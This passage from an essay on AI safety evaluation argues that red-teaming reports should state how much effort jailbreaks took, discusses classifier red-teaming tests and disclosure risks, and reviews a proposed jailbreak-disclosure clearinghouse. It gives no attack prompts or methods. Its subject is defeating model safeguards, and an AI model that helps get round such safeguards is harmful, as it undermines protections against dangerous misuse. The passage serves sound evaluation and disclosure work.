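Cunningham and colleagues fill in the first half of the table fairly well. Several blanks are reasonable, since a paper about safeguards doesn't need a laboratory trial. But authors should write "not measured" in those blanks, because readers may otherwise assume that the missing work is trivial.

The missing information about reuse matters more, because readers can't tell whether the finished jailbreak works unchanged on new questions or needs adapting each time.

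Some of the filled entries also need explanation. Anthropic counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who weren't really red-teaming. This rule could also exclude a skilled attacker whose prompts rarely triggered a refusal, which would make the total effort look smaller than it was. An answer that matches an unguarded model's answer can still be wrong, because the unguarded model may have been wrong too.

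*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming research should focus on realistic threats. The table can help, because authors who have to write down the attacker's skill, tools and access will notice if no real attacker is likely to have that combination.

Threat assessments often repeat other people's figures. An assessment can't supply details that the original research left out, but it can state what kind of effort each figure measures. The same number can be a very different warning depending on whether, for example, 30 hours is how long an expert took to find a method or how long the method takes to use.

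### Could the details help attackers?

Reporting effort carries some risk. If a paper reports that a tester broke a model in ten minutes with a public technique, attackers learn that a quick search for the technique is worthwhile, even if the paper doesn't name it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that published details of an evaluation can help malicious users or draw their attention.

Most of the table reveals nothing about how an attack works. The total hours, the testers' qualifications and the comparison without AI are usually safe to publish. The riskiest entries are the tools and the discovery time for a weakness that still exists. A developer can withhold these until it has fixed the weakness, then publish them without the prompt.

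It can also help to report effort in ranges, such as under one hour, one to 10 hours, 10 to 100 hours, and 100 to 1,000 hours. AISI's two jailbreaks, which took 10 minutes and more than 7 hours, would fall into different ranges. However, if a developer raised the time needed to break its model from 11 hours to 90, the reported range would not change, even though the attack would take about eight times as long.

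McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show details too sensitive to publish at all to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the developer's report. The EU Code has a similar arrangement, under which the AI Office receives the full report, except what national security law requires the developer to remove, and the public gets a summary where necessary.

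This works only if the outside body can check what it vouches for. The Code requires outside evaluators to have relevant expertise and adequate access, which can include versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluator should also report how long it spent, or its statement will have the same gap as the report it supports.

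### Hours that nobody recorded

A more practical objection is that researchers rarely log their failures. They may try ideas for weeks before one looks promising enough to become a project, and by then they can only guess how long the earlier attempts took.

Computers already record part of this work, including queries, tokens and dates. Anthropic used such logs to estimate the hours spent in its first large test of the classifiers. The estimate was imprecise, but still far more useful to a reader than none. Reporting these figures should take little time. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for their standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

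Self-reports are less reliable. In the later tests, participants reported their development time when they submitted a jailbreak attempt. Someone who worked for a week and gave up without submitting would have had no chance to report those hours. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking all participants for their hours at fixed intervals, even if they have found nothing.

The time spent building tools for several projects is harder to count. Suppose a team spends 500 hours writing attack software and then breaks five models in 10 hours each. If the 500 hours are divided evenly among the models, the total is 110 hours per model. If the team then breaks five more at the same speed, the total drops to 60 hours per model, although no model has become easier to break. The team should report the 500 hours and the 10 hours per model separately, so that readers can judge how many attackers are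 likely to share the software.

### The appeal of a striking number

Better records won't help if authors still choose the most dramatic figure. Developers benefit from large totals, such as thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, while their critics benefit from small ones, which attract readers and put pressure on companies. Both kinds of figure can be accurate for the same model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explained what its $58 figure covered, but that explanation didn't appear in the headline about a nuclear bomb.

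A paper or threat assessment should put the figure that most changes the meaning of a headline number right next to that number, not just in an appendix table, because most people will see only the abstract or the press release. For Anthropic's production classifiers, the result could be written as "one participant found a high-risk jailbreak in 30 hours, while all participants together spent about 1,736".

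Authors can also record some decisions before they see the results. STREAM includes a criterion for stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer recorded this in advance. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports stated such conditions concretely. A red team could similarly state its main measure of effort, and the point at which it will stop, before testing begins.

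Full disclosure lets readers see a test's weaknesses but doesn't fix them. A developer that reports two hours of red-teaming, for example, has still done only two hours. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluations in it are badly flawed.

### A proposal for disclosing jailbreaks

Some researchers would publish more if their agreements with developers allowed it. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research nonprofit MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI proposed a new disclosure system. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, and that both companies require non-disclosure agreements in their programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Anthropic's covers even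 jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it gives permission to disclose them. Researchers bound by these terms may be unable to publish how long a jailbreak took to find.

Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

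Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- Let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and let them tell governments and other affected companies.
- Publish the criteria for grading jailbreaks, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
- Regularly share data on jailbreaks and fixes with other developers.

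One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the Center's existing process.

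Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Either side could be right about a particular jailbreak, so a single deadline for every fix would be hard to justify. A deadline is also of little use for open-weight models, because developers can't patch them after release.

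Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer's records of its model's dangers could help someone sue the developer for negligence. This risk could discourage a developer from recording that its staff broke a model in ten minutes. Voluntary reporting may therefore be least complete for the weakest safeguards, which is a good argument for making some reporting compulsory.

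The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Those statistics could mislead readers unless they also include the hours spent finding the jailbreaks. Suppose researchers find ten jailbreaks in one model after 10,000 hours and five in another after 100 hours. The average jailbreak took 1,000 hours to find in the first model and 20 in the second. Publishing only the counts would make the better-protected model look worse and give its developer a reason to invite fewer testers.
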